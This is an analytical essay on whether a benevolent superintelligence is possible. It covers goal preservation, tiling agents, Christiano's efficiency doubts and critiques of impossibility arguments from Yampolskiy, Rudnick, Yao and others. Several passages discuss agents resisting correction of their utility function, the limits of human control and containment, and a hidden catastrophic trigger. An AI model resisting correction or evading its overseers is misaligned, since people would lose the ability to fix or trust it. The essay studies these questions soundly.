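Goal preservation protects bad goals as well as good ones. If designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function and later try to correct it, Everitt and colleagues expect the agent to resist. The same problem can arise in a system meant to learn what people value. If a realistic agent learns by having its utility function replaced, it has an incentive to stop itself from learning, because each replacement is a loss by its current goal.

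Designers could avoid this by giving the system a fixed goal that refers to facts it has yet to discover. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Proving the conjecture changes how the agent acts but not its utility function. Similarly, a system with the fixed goal of doing whatever is good for people could change its beliefs about what that is. It would still defend its makers' definition of "good for people", including any mistakes in it.

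### Trusting a successor

A system that improves itself may become very different from the original, so keeping its goal means trusting a more capable agent to pursue it. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), there is no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same. A person trying to build a benevolent AI faces a version of the same problem.

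The problem is hard even for an idealised agent. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove the action is safe, and wants to build a successor that works the same way. It can't check every future action of the successor, so it needs to prove in general that whatever the successor proves is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that the agent cannot prove this even about its own reasoning.

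The obstacle is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if the system could prove it, then the system can already prove the statement. A system that could prove that everything it proves is true could prove, in particular, that 0 = 1 would be true if the system could prove it. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for this reason when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

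An agent can justify activating a successor that reasons by weaker methods, but self-improvement would make little sense if every generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power.

Researchers call this the study of "tiling" agents. A set of properties tiles if agents that have it, and whose successors have it, avoid changing it when they modify themselves. According to Arbital, by early 2017 researchers had specified agents that could reason about themselves, handle uncertainty about mathematics and keep their preferences. These agents needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of size n takes 2^(2^n) steps, one of size 10 takes 2^1024, or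 about 10^308, so nobody could run such an agent.

These specifications allowed any utility function. Someone who thinks that every AI will end up valuing sapient life must claim that researchers could make the procedure efficient for agents with that goal, but never for agents with the goal of making paperclips. Pessimists about benevolence must make the opposite claim. Neither claim seems plausible without a reason why an agent's goal would affect the procedure's efficiency.

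The research is still a long way from real systems. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski describes tiling results as very theoretical and says he knows of nobody else still working on the problem. He has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because he thinks results about probabilities can be strong enough without it. One earlier probabilistic result depends on agents that can look ahead to the output of any computation, including their own. An agent can easily trust a successor if it can foresee everything the successor will do, but a successor worth building would act in ways the agent can't foresee in detail.

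In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026), Demski describes an incremental advance. His 2024 paper treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always worked and had known effects. His 2025 paper allows that any action might disrupt the agent's own computation, as could happen in a real machine.

*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes another approach, giving a system goals about how its goals may change. One set of these "metagoals" leads the system towards a state in which its goals barely change, and another lets them keep changing at a measured pace. The first set relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Under this theorem, a process that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion at each step will settle at the same point wherever it starts. A system that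 used such a process might end up with stable goals other than those its makers gave it, so they would also have to ensure that the process settled on good ones.

### Christiano's doubts about efficiency

Geraschenko (2016) objected in a comment on the Arbital entry that an agent that keeps its goals might still be weak. Christiano (2015) had raised more specific doubts a few weeks earlier, in an exchange with Yudkowsky on the same page.

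Yudkowsky first asked whether the thesis would count as true if a paperclip maximiser could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically sophisticated. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap must shrink towards zero as systems become more sophisticated. Even if 50% efficiency were enough, he would have called the thesis very likely but not 99% certain.

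Yudkowsky offered two guesses about the failure Christiano had in mind. One was that superintelligences might be unable to optimise anything in the outside world, only something like an internal reward. The other was that no efficient agent with a single goal could become very large or improve itself, because reflective stability was unsolvable in the limit. Christiano replied that both guesses roughly described what he was imagining, and that they did not seem meaningfully distinct given how little anyone understood. In the full thread under the Arbital entry, he suggested three ways the failure could happen.

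A powerful agent might contain many internal processes, some of which become good at spreading themselves instead of serving the agent's goal, much as a department in a large organisation can come to work mainly for its own growth. Suppressing them would take constant effort. An agent that only wanted to reproduce and expand its influence would have an advantage, because it could make less effort and let competition shape its internal character. Christiano concedes that any agent may need to suppress such processes to act competently at all, in which case the benevolent agent would need no extra effort.

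He next suggests that some useful algorithms may, at their core, optimise only their own sensory inputs. Making them serve a goal in the outside world might then use up a constant fraction of the agent's resources, however large the agent grew. An agent whose goal was for people to actually be well would lose those resources, while one whose goal was only a high reading on its own sensors would not.

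The remaining possibility is that an agent's goals have to shape its behaviour at every level, because no general-purpose work serves all goals equally well. In Christiano's example, a system devotes 0.0000001% of its storage, or one part in a billion, to its goals. If describing people's good took a megabyte, only parts of the system of at least a petabyte could hold the description within that budget. A paperclip goal that fitted into a kilobyte could guide parts a thousand times smaller. Christiano notes that a system could use an indirect description, such as "whatever is written in the envelope over there". But if even that were longer than the simplest goals, the system would still lose some efficiency.

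Only this last mechanism clearly supports Christiano's suspicion that human values are more likely to be lost than the goal of making paperclips. A paperclip maximiser would also have to suppress processes that depart from its goal, and it also wants something in the outside world. So Christiano's other mechanisms, if real, favour agents that want influence or good sensor readings over both paperclip maximisers and benevolent agents.

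The last mechanism is less serious if much of an agent's work is the same whatever its goal. An accountant does much the same work for a hospital as for an arms manufacturer. A department that produces steel does not need a theory of human welfare, but it does need to know not to poison the river. A benevolent system would have to pass many such restrictions down to its parts, while a paperclip maximiser could ignore most of them unless people could retaliate. This is probably a real disadvantage for the benevolent system, although a list of restrictions may be much shorter than a full description of what is good for people.

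Christiano put less weight on these mechanisms than on his general point that "we really don't know what's going on here". He saw only one robust argument for the thesis, that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal. That argument shows nothing about efficiency. If he is right about human values, alignment could at best produce a benevolent superintelligence weaker than its rivals.

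### What a handicap would cost

How much weaker a benevolent system would be matters. Yudkowsky argued that at 95% efficiency, an agent with human values would have no disadvantage in colonising other galaxies or in taking over the world during an intelligence explosion (a rapid sequence of self-improvements), and little disadvantage in a slower transition. Christiano called a loss of that size "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic", and gave a toy model to show why.

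In Christiano's model, two projects compete, and the more productive one takes over the world. Luck, talent and other factors make productivity vary a lot, so he assumes that it has a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of 2. The natural logarithm of each project's productivity then follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. A project that is 5% less efficient has its productivity multiplied by 0.95, which shifts the centre of its curve by ln 0.95 ≈ −0.051.

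The handicapped project wins if its logarithm comes out higher than the other's. The difference between two independent bell curves is another bell curve, with standard deviation 0.693 × √2 ≈ 0.980. If e is the handicapped project's relative efficiency, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x, the chance that it wins is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln e}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

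For e = 0.95 this is Φ(−0.051/0.980) = Φ(−0.052) ≈ 0.48, which matches Christiano's figure of 48%. If the benevolent project is half as efficient, ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693 and P = Φ(−0.707) ≈ 0.24, about half the 50% chance it would have at equal efficiency.

The result is less reassuring if the race is long, because luck averages out, as Christiano notes. Suppose the race has ten stages with independent luck in each, and the project with the higher average logarithm wins. The standard deviation of the difference between the two averages then shrinks by a factor of √10, while the handicap stays the same.

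| Efficiency of the handicapped project | Chance of winning a single contest | Chance of winning over ten stages |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 48% | 43% |
| 50% | 24% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 0.9% | practically none |

The 48% also depends on how much projects differ for other reasons. If the standard deviation were a factor of 1.1 instead of 2, as it might be if every project used nearly the same technology, the project with a 5% handicap would win a single contest only 35% of the time. The proportional loss also grows with the number of competitors. With ten projects and the original spread, a 5% handicap lowers one project's chance of winning from 10% to about 8.9%, compared with a drop from 50% to 48% when there are two.

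Based on the model and his other views, Christiano guessed that the overall loss from a small inefficiency might be tenths of a percent, and thought that even slight coordination between the competitors could avoid it. He worried more that people might badly underestimate the handicap, because he thought it was easy to argue loosely that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. In the model, a project with that handicap has no realistic chance. The model therefore shows that a small inefficiency is tolerable, but doesn't show how large the inefficiency would be.

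### Goals under pressure from rivals

Rivals could also make an agent want to change its goals. Miller and colleagues begin with a standard problem about promises. An AI would be better off if Alice were nice to it, so it promises her a reward. Once she has been nice, the AI no longer gains anything by giving her the reward. Alice foresees this, so she is mean. If the AI could visibly rewrite its utility function so that it hated breaking promises, she would trust it, and it would do better even as judged by its old goals.

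This is Bostrom's exception about impressing others, and it is consistent with the Gandhi argument because the agent still judges the change by its old goal. Miller and colleagues expect such changes when the agent expects the change to advance its old goal, cares how others will treat it, and has a utility function that others can at least partly observe.

Some of these changes, such as a strong aversion to breaking promises, would be harmless or even welcome for a benevolent system. Others would be harder to accept. A system that cares about people is easy to blackmail, because someone can pressure it by threatening them. It might discourage such threats by making itself hate giving in to blackmail. But if someone took hostages anyway, it would let the hostages die rather than give in.

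Small changes can also add up to the loss of the original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and rewrite themselves to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its values. They now value the extra thumbtacks more than the lost paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser approved of both changes, but it now wants a universe without paperclips. A benevolent system could lose its concern for people in the same way.

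As a remedy, Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent that changes its goals should also make itself unwilling to accept any later change that would be worse by its original goal. However, potential allies will trust such an agent less, because its original goal still limits which changes it will accept.

How far this process goes depends on the environment. An AI that is by far the most powerful agent has no need to please anyone, and Miller and colleagues accept that the full orthogonality thesis applies to it. If a few other agents are powerful enough to matter, the AI will probably modify its goals somewhat. The worst case is what they call a hyper-competitive environment, where many AIs with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive, slightly less competitive ones die, and the AIs do not coordinate to limit the competition.

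In that environment, an AI gains an advantage by shifting a little weight from its original goals to goals that win other agents' support. Its rivals have to do the same or die, so the weight on every AI's original goals shrinks to almost nothing. Survivors may converge on nearly the same utility function, optimised for survival. Miller and colleagues compare them to firms under perfect competition, which compete away all their profits. An AI that started out wanting people to flourish might still give that goal some weight, but it would have no resources to spare for it.

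This is a counterexample to Miller and colleagues' strong thesis, which covers every environment, but not to their weak thesis, which requires only some suitable environment. The argument for a benevolent superintelligence needs only the weak thesis, and a world with one dominant benevolent system would be a suitable environment. But whether such a system lasts depends on its environment as well as its design. Even a perfectly designed benevolent system could lose its goals or its influence when competing with rivals that nobody had designed to be benevolent.

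The AIs could escape if they agreed to limit how much of their original goals each would give up. Each would worry that the others might cheat, but an AI gains from changing its goals only if others can observe the change, so cheating is harder to hide. Miller and colleagues think this would make the agreement more stable, though an AI could still break it by showing its new goals to one neighbour and hiding them from everyone else.

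## Claims that an aligned superintelligence is impossible

Rivals might wear down a benevolent system's goals, but only in some environments. Several authors make the stronger claim that nobody could align a superintelligence in any environment. If they are right, a benevolent superintelligence may be impossible, and the argument from orthogonality must be flawed.

A proof can easily fall short of showing that an aligned superintelligence is impossible. It may show only that no method can check every system, which leaves open that some systems are good. It may show that people could not control a superintelligence, although a benevolent one would want people's good whether or not they controlled it. Some authors count a system as aligned only if it never makes a mistake, but kind people make mistakes too. Others argue that good systems are a vanishingly small share of possible systems, but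 that share can still contain many systems.

### Undecidability

A problem is decidable if some algorithm gives the correct yes-or-no answer in every case. The halting problem asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that it is undecidable. If a program H could always answer correctly, someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it ran forever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

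Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, where a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to alignment. Given any program P, one can write a new program that first runs P and then, if P finishes, behaves as an aligned AI would. If an AI that never does anything does not count as aligned, the new program is aligned exactly when P finishes. A method that could check any program for alignment would therefore solve the halting problem.

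Rice's theorem rules out a general method for checking whether a program is aligned, but it does not rule out aligned programs. The theorem applies only to properties that some programs have. If no program were aligned, alignment would be decidable, because a checker that always answered "no" would always be right. Likewise, anyone who uses the theorem to show that no general method can identify an aligned superintelligence has to assume that some program is an aligned superintelligence.

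People can also prove things about particular programs. If a program counts down from ten and then stops, they can tell from its code that it will stop, without running it. Computers can often predict the outcome of an algorithm before running it too, though no single method works for all algorithms. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) therefore goes too far when it takes the halting problem to mean that computers cannot predict the outcome of their algorithms before running them.

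Melo and colleagues propose building systems that are aligned by construction instead of checking arbitrary ones afterwards. They argue that a finite set of operations, each provably aligned, can generate an endless list of provably aligned AIs. Similarly, adding 2 to an even number or doubling it always gives an even number, so if you start with an even number, the result of any sequence of these steps is known to be even without checking it. Melo and colleagues also want every system to be guaranteed to stop after a finite number of steps.

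It is less clear that this method could produce a benevolent superintelligence. Each step preserves evenness but may not preserve "good for people", since two medicines that are each safe can be dangerous together. The builders would also need a precise criterion of alignment before they could prove that a system meets it. Even if nobody ever uses the proposal to build anything very capable, it shows that impossibility does not follow from undecidability.

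Undecidability also affects attempts to confine a superintelligence. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) assumes that a superintelligence will include a program that can run every program a computer could run, on input as complex as the state of the world. It argues that strict containment would require simulating this program, which is infeasible in theory and in practice.

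People would need containment mainly for a superintelligence they did not trust. A benevolent one also could not always determine whether a program it was about to run would do harm, but it could decline to run any program it could not show to be safe. It would then reject some harmless programs, and no theorem rules out a check that makes only that kind of mistake.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* uses Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. A benevolent superintelligence may well be unpredictable. But a chess player who cannot predict any of AlphaZero's moves can still predict that it will win. Similarly, people might have good reason to expect that a benevolent system would try to treat a disease without being able to foresee how.

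### Whether people could stay in control

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that humanity cannot remain fully and safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. This claim is broader than that of the research he co-authored on how AIs might change their goals under pressure from rivals.

Yudkowsky argues that "friendly AI is impossible" is a claim about every possible mind, so one counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy replies that computer scientists normally make sure a problem is not unsolvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable in principle. Yudkowsky also distinguishes between proving something impossible from stated axioms and merely seeing no way to do it. Yampolskiy says he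 is aiming for impossibility in the first sense.

His demand for a proof that the problem is solvable is reasonable if people are about to stake humanity's future on a solution. But the lack of such a proof does not prove that the problem is unsolvable, so Yudkowsky's point stands.

Yampolskiy focuses on what he considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, reasoning that a solution to it would also handle easier cases. But failure in the hardest case would not show that the easier ones are unsolvable. He accepts that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and he leaves the cases in between for later work. These might include a digital copy of a kind person that runs very fast but never rewrites itself.

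His standard of success is also very high. He thinks we can hope for "safer AI" at best, not 100% safe AI, and that this is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. A 0.1% chance that a system would turn against people is a reason for caution and may make it wrong to build, but it doesn't prove that an aligned system is impossible, because the system would not turn against people in the other 99.9% of cases.

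A superintelligence can be benevolent without being under human control. For example, it might disobey a cruel government to protect people from it. A superintelligence that obeyed that government would be under human control but not benevolent. If Yampolskiy is right that a superintelligence can't be controlled, people would have to rely on its good will, so it would matter more whether that good will was real.

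Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, goes further and argues that there is no possible world in which humans control a superintelligence. In a shortened form, the argument is:

1. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.
2. Anyone who significantly limits what a superintelligence can do is at least as intelligent as it is.
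3. If humans solved the control problem, at least one human would significantly limit what a superintelligence can do.
4. That human would be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts 1.

Premise 2 is the doubtful one. Rudnick himself describes a parasitic fungus that controls an ant, making it bite down on a leaf high in a tree, even though the fungus is less intelligent than the ant. He therefore limits the premise to superintelligences and suggests that greater intelligence may make a difference beyond some threshold, but admits that the true explanation is unknown. He supports the premise by comparing control to a chess match against AlphaZero in which the only rules are the laws of physics. But chess players start with equal forces and neither designed the other, whereas people who build a superintelligence have a chance to influence what it wants beforehand.

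In reply to this objection, Rudnick grants that it is logically possible for people to give an AI a goal that it keeps as it becomes superintelligent, or for a superintelligence to consent to a limit. But he argues that neither would be "significant" control, which has to last as long as the AI does. Only the AI's own motivation would keep the goal in place, and something as small as a cosmic ray flipping a bit might change it. So we could not know the goal would last.

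This argument is too weak to support a claim about all possible worlds. Rudnick would have to show that the goal never lasts, but in some possible worlds no cosmic ray strikes and the AI keeps its goal to the end. His reason for denying that keeping the goal is control also describes benevolence quite well. A benevolent superintelligence would go on caring about people because it wanted to, without anyone forcing it.

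### Machines that maintain themselves

The systems theorist Forrest Landry and the writer Remmelt Ellen argue more directly against the possibility of a benevolent superintelligence, because they think their argument applies whatever the system's goals are. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts named after their theory, limits the argument to AI comprehensive enough to form a self-sufficient machine ecosystem, which would run its own mines, chemical plants and chip factories.

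The argument is that the system's parts would wear out, so it would have to keep replacing them, and the replacements would vary. Parts whose effects happened to help them get maintained and copied would become more common, as in natural selection. *The Control Problem*, a forum post based on Landry's ideas, stresses that machines and people need different environments. Making computer chips, for instance, takes conditions that no human body could survive. Over time, the system's combined effects would make the Earth better for machines and worse for living things. *Substrate Needs Convergence* calls it "impossible in principle" to make such a system compatible with biological life. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary for general readers, predicts the end of all carbon-based life.

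Ellen argues that even a benevolent superintelligence could not be counted on to notice and prevent this danger, because no system can track all the side effects of its own parts. Monitoring one part takes several others, which have side effects too. Perfect copying would not be enough, because an exact copy of a harmless program can do harm in new surroundings.

Ellen is right that a system cannot monitor itself completely. Its control would therefore be incomplete, but it might still be adequate. The human immune system misses some dangerous cells, and most people still live for decades. Ellen accepts that the question is whether the possible control is at least as great as the necessary control. Answering it would require estimates of both, which a description of the mechanism does not provide.

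Disaster can remain unlikely even if the risk never reaches zero. Suppose the chance of fatal drift is 1% in the first century and halves in every century after that. The total risk over all time is then at most 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + ... = 2%. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, disaster would eventually be practically certain. So Landry and Ellen have to show that even a system that kept getting better at reducing the risk could not reduce it fast enough to avoid this near-certainty.

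Their argument may deserve more work. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* takes no side on whether it is true, but reports that its writer became less sceptical after understanding it better. The argument would not cover a superintelligence that depended on people to make its chips, or one that foresaw the drift and shut down in time. And a superintelligence that protected people for a thousand years before drift defeated it would still have been benevolent.

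### Five claimed impossibilities

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that alignment through machine learning is logically contradictory. People use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for behaving well in the real world. Yao says that teaching a system a rule requires comprehensive examples, which nobody can produce without already knowing the whole rule. But learners don't need comprehensive examples. A child can learn to recognise dogs from a few dozen examples, and parents can supply them without being able to define a dog. The child will sometimes be wrong, so Yao's argument is at most an argument against perfect safety.

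Yao then offers five mathematical "pillars". They rely on a strict definition, under which a system is perfectly safe only if no possible input leads to a harmful output.

**Safe systems are too rare to find.** Yao claims that safe settings of a neural network's parameters have measure zero. Measure generalises length, area and volume. A line has zero area although it contains infinitely many points, so a set of measure zero need not be empty. Computers store only rational numbers, which have measure zero among the real numbers. Every network ever run on a digital computer therefore belongs to a set of measure zero.

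The theorem also seems to be false. Yao gives each network a safety margin, which is roughly the distance between its inputs and the boundary where its behaviour changes, and counts a network as robustly safe if the margin is at least ε. He says that the margin changes continuously with the parameters, but argues that an arbitrarily small change can always push it below ε. For a safe network, this is possible only if the margin is exactly ε. If the margin is 0.3 and ε is 0.1, continuity guarantees that every sufficiently small change leaves the margin above 0.1. The network is then surrounded by other safe networks, which fill a region with a volume greater than zero.

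Yao reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 0.01. If such policies had measure zero, the sample should have contained none. Yao also tries to prove that if perfectly safe systems have measure zero, so do systems within any small error tolerance. The proof assumes that every system with an error rate of at most ε also has an error rate below some smaller δ. The implication holds only in the other direction, just as making at most one mistake means making at most ten.

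Another theorem is meant to show that training will almost never reach a safe network. Yao assumes that safe networks form an extremely thin set within the space of all networks, and that training moves through that space without being drawn to them. But developers steer training towards what they want. Networks that play excellent chess are also a minute share of all possible networks, yet training finds them.

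**Nobody could check that a system is safe.** Yao gets a standard kind of result by turning any logical formula into a system that behaves safely on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. Checking that the system is perfectly safe then means checking that the formula is true for every input, which is coNP-complete. Nobody knows an efficient method that works for every formula, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof is about the difficulty of telling safe systems from unsafe ones, and it uses both kinds, since the system is perfectly safe whenever the formula is always true.

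Yao's proof also applies only if the tolerated error rate is below 2^-m, where m is the system's number of yes-or-no inputs. He thinks society will demand an error rate of at most 10^-9, and 10^-9 is below 2^-m only if m is 29 or less. Such a system has at most about 537 million input combinations, and an ordinary computer could test them all. For larger systems, about three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10^-9.

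Random tests can miss inputs that an adversary would choose. Yao argues that a highly capable AI makes every deployment a worst case, because it searches for gaps in its restrictions. But he is describing an AI whose objectives conflict with human values, and a benevolent one would look for the same gaps to avoid them.

Yao also describes a system with a secret trigger for catastrophic behaviour, and claims that detecting the trigger would be as hard as breaking a code. But in his construction about half of all inputs set off the trigger, so ten random tests would miss it only about one time in a thousand.

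**Nobody could collect enough data on rare disasters.** To have a 95% chance of seeing a disaster that happens once in a million cases, a system needs about three million independent examples. This limits learning by trial and error, but people have learned to fear a large nuclear war without living through one, by reasoning from physics and smaller disasters. A superintelligence should be better at this. Yao's other learning theorem assumes that safe systems have measure zero, so it doesn't apply if that assumption is false.

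**No feasible network could store the safety rules.** Unlike the others, this claim is about whether a safe system could exist at all. Yao argues that safety consists of a huge number of arbitrary rules, such as laws and cultural taboos, and that no feasible network could store them all. He only sketches a proof and doesn't estimate how much information the rules contain or how much a network can hold.

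The claim also conflicts with Yao's definition of safety. A system that gives the same harmless reply to every input never causes harm by this definition, and it takes almost no information to describe. Yao uses such a system when he calculates how rare safe systems are, and he writes that "safety is a highly compressible concept". A useful system would need to know much more, but it could look up a country's laws when needed, as a careful visitor does.

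There are 2^(2^m) ways to give a yes-or-no answer to every combination of m yes-or-no inputs, and Yao's calculation of rarity makes the extreme assumption that only one of them is safe. With ten inputs there are 1,024 combinations, so the safe share is 2^-1024, or about 10^-308. If instead either answer were harmless for 1,000 of the combinations, and only the other 24 had a forbidden answer, the safe share would be 2^-24, or about one in 17 million.

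**Training for capability makes systems less safe.** Yao claims that changes that make a system more capable generally make it less safe, because capability comes from smoothing over broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions. This argument, too, is only a sketch, and the pattern is unlikely to hold everywhere, because a system that understands language better can also understand a warning better. Even if Yao is right about the general pattern, he has shown only that one way of building systems tends to make them less safe.

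Yao correctly claims that for any finite set of tests, some dangerous system would pass them all. He also claims that for any list of alignment techniques, there is some system that none of them can make safe. That is false as he states it, because a technique could replace every system with one that always refuses. He says his results are "not a declaration of impossibility", and one path he leaves open is developing systems that are safe by construction.

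### Alignment without guarantees

Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reaches a more modest conclusion than its title suggests. He argues that alignment is poorly defined, that nobody can reliably guarantee it in open-ended use, and that it would not be enough to keep society safe. But he accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

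Part of Großmann's argument about definition concerns hindsight. Suppose an AI had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2000. By the standards of the time, this would have been aligned behaviour. If Transformers later caused a disaster, someone who judged alignment by results would have to say that the AI had been misaligned all along. Großmann concludes that people should judge a system against a target fixed in advance. Benevolence already works like this, since it depends on a system's goals and not on the results of its actions.

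He also worries that an AI could change the values by which people judge it, for instance by making them more accepting of AI agency. This is a serious problem for a superintelligence whose goal is to satisfy people, because it could succeed by making them easier to satisfy. A goal that includes people's freedom to run their own lives would be safer, provided the system could not also redefine freedom.

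Großmann cites Agarwal's 2026 proof that checking alignment is computationally hard for simple networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program. He notes that these are worst-case results, which do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify. He also discusses Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal that combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Its guarantees are only as good as the model and the specification, and the same would be true of systems built by the method of Melo and colleagues.

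One of the results he cites limits what a benevolent system could do. Mattsson and colleagues show, in a game-theoretic model, that if an AI cannot tell well-meaning users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the well-meaning users also helps the malicious ones. A benevolent superintelligence would therefore sometimes have to give well-meaning users less than full help. This does not make benevolence impossible, since locksmiths who teach classes face the same problem and can still be benevolent.

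Großmann points out that rare failures add up. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it ten million times a day, it fails about ten times a day. Yao similarly calculates that a system with an error rate of 10^-9 that makes 1,000 decisions a second would cause a catastrophe about every 11.6 days. Yao's calculation assumes every error is a catastrophe. A system that cared about people would have reason to make its errors small and reversible, for example by testing a drug on a few volunteers before giving it to everyone.

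Großmann's argument that alignment is not enough concerns groups of models. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Organisations of several such models met business goals more effectively than single models, but scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann admits that neither this study nor the others he cites established that the individual models were perfectly aligned.

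Even so, the experiment is evidence against combining many copies of kind people, one of the more promising routes to a benevolent superintelligence. It is weaker evidence against a single system that wants what is good for people. Such a system would care about the combined effects of its actions, including those on institutions and other AIs, because those effects are part of what happens to people. It might still predict those effects badly.

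### Which claims would refute the possibility

Even if all these claims were true, most would leave a benevolent superintelligence possible. The exceptions are Landry and Ellen's argument about self-sufficient machines and Yao's claim about storage.

| Claim | What it would rule out if sound | Would it refute a benevolent superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is undecidable (Melo and colleagues) | A method that can check every system | No |
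| Strict containment is infeasible (Alfonseca and colleagues) | Reliably confining a system that can run any program | No |
| Advanced AI is not fully controllable (Yampolskiy) | Complete and certain human control | No |
| Humans control a superintelligence in no possible world (Rudnick) | Human control that lasts as long as the system | No |
| Self-sufficient machines make the Earth uninhabitable (*Substrate Needs Convergence*) | Self-sufficient machine ecosystems that remain compatible with life | Only for systems of this kind, and only in the long run |
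| Safe networks have measure zero (Yao) | Finding a safe network by chance | No |
| Checking safety is coNP-complete (Yao) | An efficient check that works for every system | No |
| Rare disasters provide too little data (Yao) | Learning to avoid them from experience alone | No |
| Safety rules do not fit in any feasible network (Yao) | Perfectly safe neural networks | Only for neural networks, and only if benevolence required perfect safety |
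| Training for capability reduces safety (Yao) | Relying on capability training to make a system safe | No |
| Nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use (Großmann) | Certifying a system once and for all | No |

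## Why being possible does not show how hard it is

Someone could refute every argument that an aligned superintelligence is impossible and still have no idea how to build one. Bostrom, who named the orthogonality thesis, writes in a footnote that almost any combination of final goal and intelligence is logically possible, but that the thesis "does not imply that it would be practically easy" to give a superintelligence a goal that respects people. This task, which he calls the value-loading problem, could be hard even for builders who already knew how to produce the intelligence.

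Bostrom thinks it would be easier to create an AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand than one with human-like values. He may be right, but this does not follow from the orthogonality thesis, because two goals can be equally possible even if one is much harder to build in.

### The steps from existence to achievement

Several steps lie between a benevolent superintelligence being possible and our having one, and any of them could fail even if all the earlier ones succeed.

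| Step | Something that fails here |
|---|---|
| Logically possible | A whole number that is both even and odd |
| Physically possible | A spaceship that travels faster than light |
| Reachable by some method people could use | The text of a lost play by Sophocles, if every copy has perished |
| Reachable by the methods in use | Gold made from lead, for a medieval alchemist |
| Recognisable when achieved | A genuine Vermeer whose owner believes it is a copy |
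| Achieved in time | A vaccine that is ready after the epidemic has ended |

Something possible can be hard to achieve for different reasons. Typing out a lost play would take a day or two, but if no copy exists, no method will tell the typist which words to type. The alchemists couldn't make gold because they had only chemistry, and being better chemists would not have helped. Physicists have since made tiny amounts of it from other elements with nuclear reactions. Someone who wants a Vermeer may already own one, but if she doesn't recognize it, she might sell it for the price of the frame.

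The arguments that a benevolent superintelligence could exist give good reason to think one is logically and physically possible. People might also be able to create one by copying a kind person, if kindness survives a great increase in power. How hard this would be in practice depends on what laboratories know in a given year, what their tests can detect and how fast their competitors are moving. Arguments about which agents are possible don't cover any of these.

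Suppose two people are certain that a benevolent superintelligence is physically possible. One gives each of the four later steps a 95% chance, assuming the steps before it succeed, so her chance that people will knowingly build one in time is 0.95^4, or about 81%. The other gives each step a 50% chance and gets about 6%. Their estimates differ this much even though they agree completely about the orthogonality thesis. Both should add something for the chance that people gamble on a system without being able to tell whether it is benevolent, and it turns out to be.

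### Choosing which goal goes in

Arbital describes two claims that go beyond physical possibility to the methods people could use to build an AI. Implementation dependence is the claim that these methods could produce AIs with or without the intended values. Value loadability is the stronger claim that at least one of these methods would let people choose an advanced AI's goal.

Raising children shows how implementation dependence could hold without value loadability. Upbringing affects whether a child becomes a kind or cruel adult, but no parent can pick a final goal and install it. If building a superintelligence is like this, some projects would produce a benevolent system and others would not, and the builders could do little more than improve the odds.

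Arbital points out that even with value loadability, builders would still need to describe a good goal. If a laboratory could load goals perfectly but described people's welfare as a high score on a health survey, it would get a superintelligence whose goal was high scores on health surveys.

Wei Dai's comment under Armstrong's post suggests that the only practical routes to superintelligence may be evolving one or uploading human minds. This would be a world without value loadability. General-purpose planners, whose goal a designer could choose, might remain worse than people until a superintelligence built better ones. A method that let a designer choose the goal would then exist, but the first agent able to use it would already have goals that no designer had chosen.

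Wei Dai wrote this in 2012, and large language models have since made the details less likely, because they are general-purpose systems built without evolution or uploading. But the worry still applies. If the only practical way to build a superintelligence is to train a network on human writing and then reward it for good answers, that method might also limit which goals the superintelligence can have.

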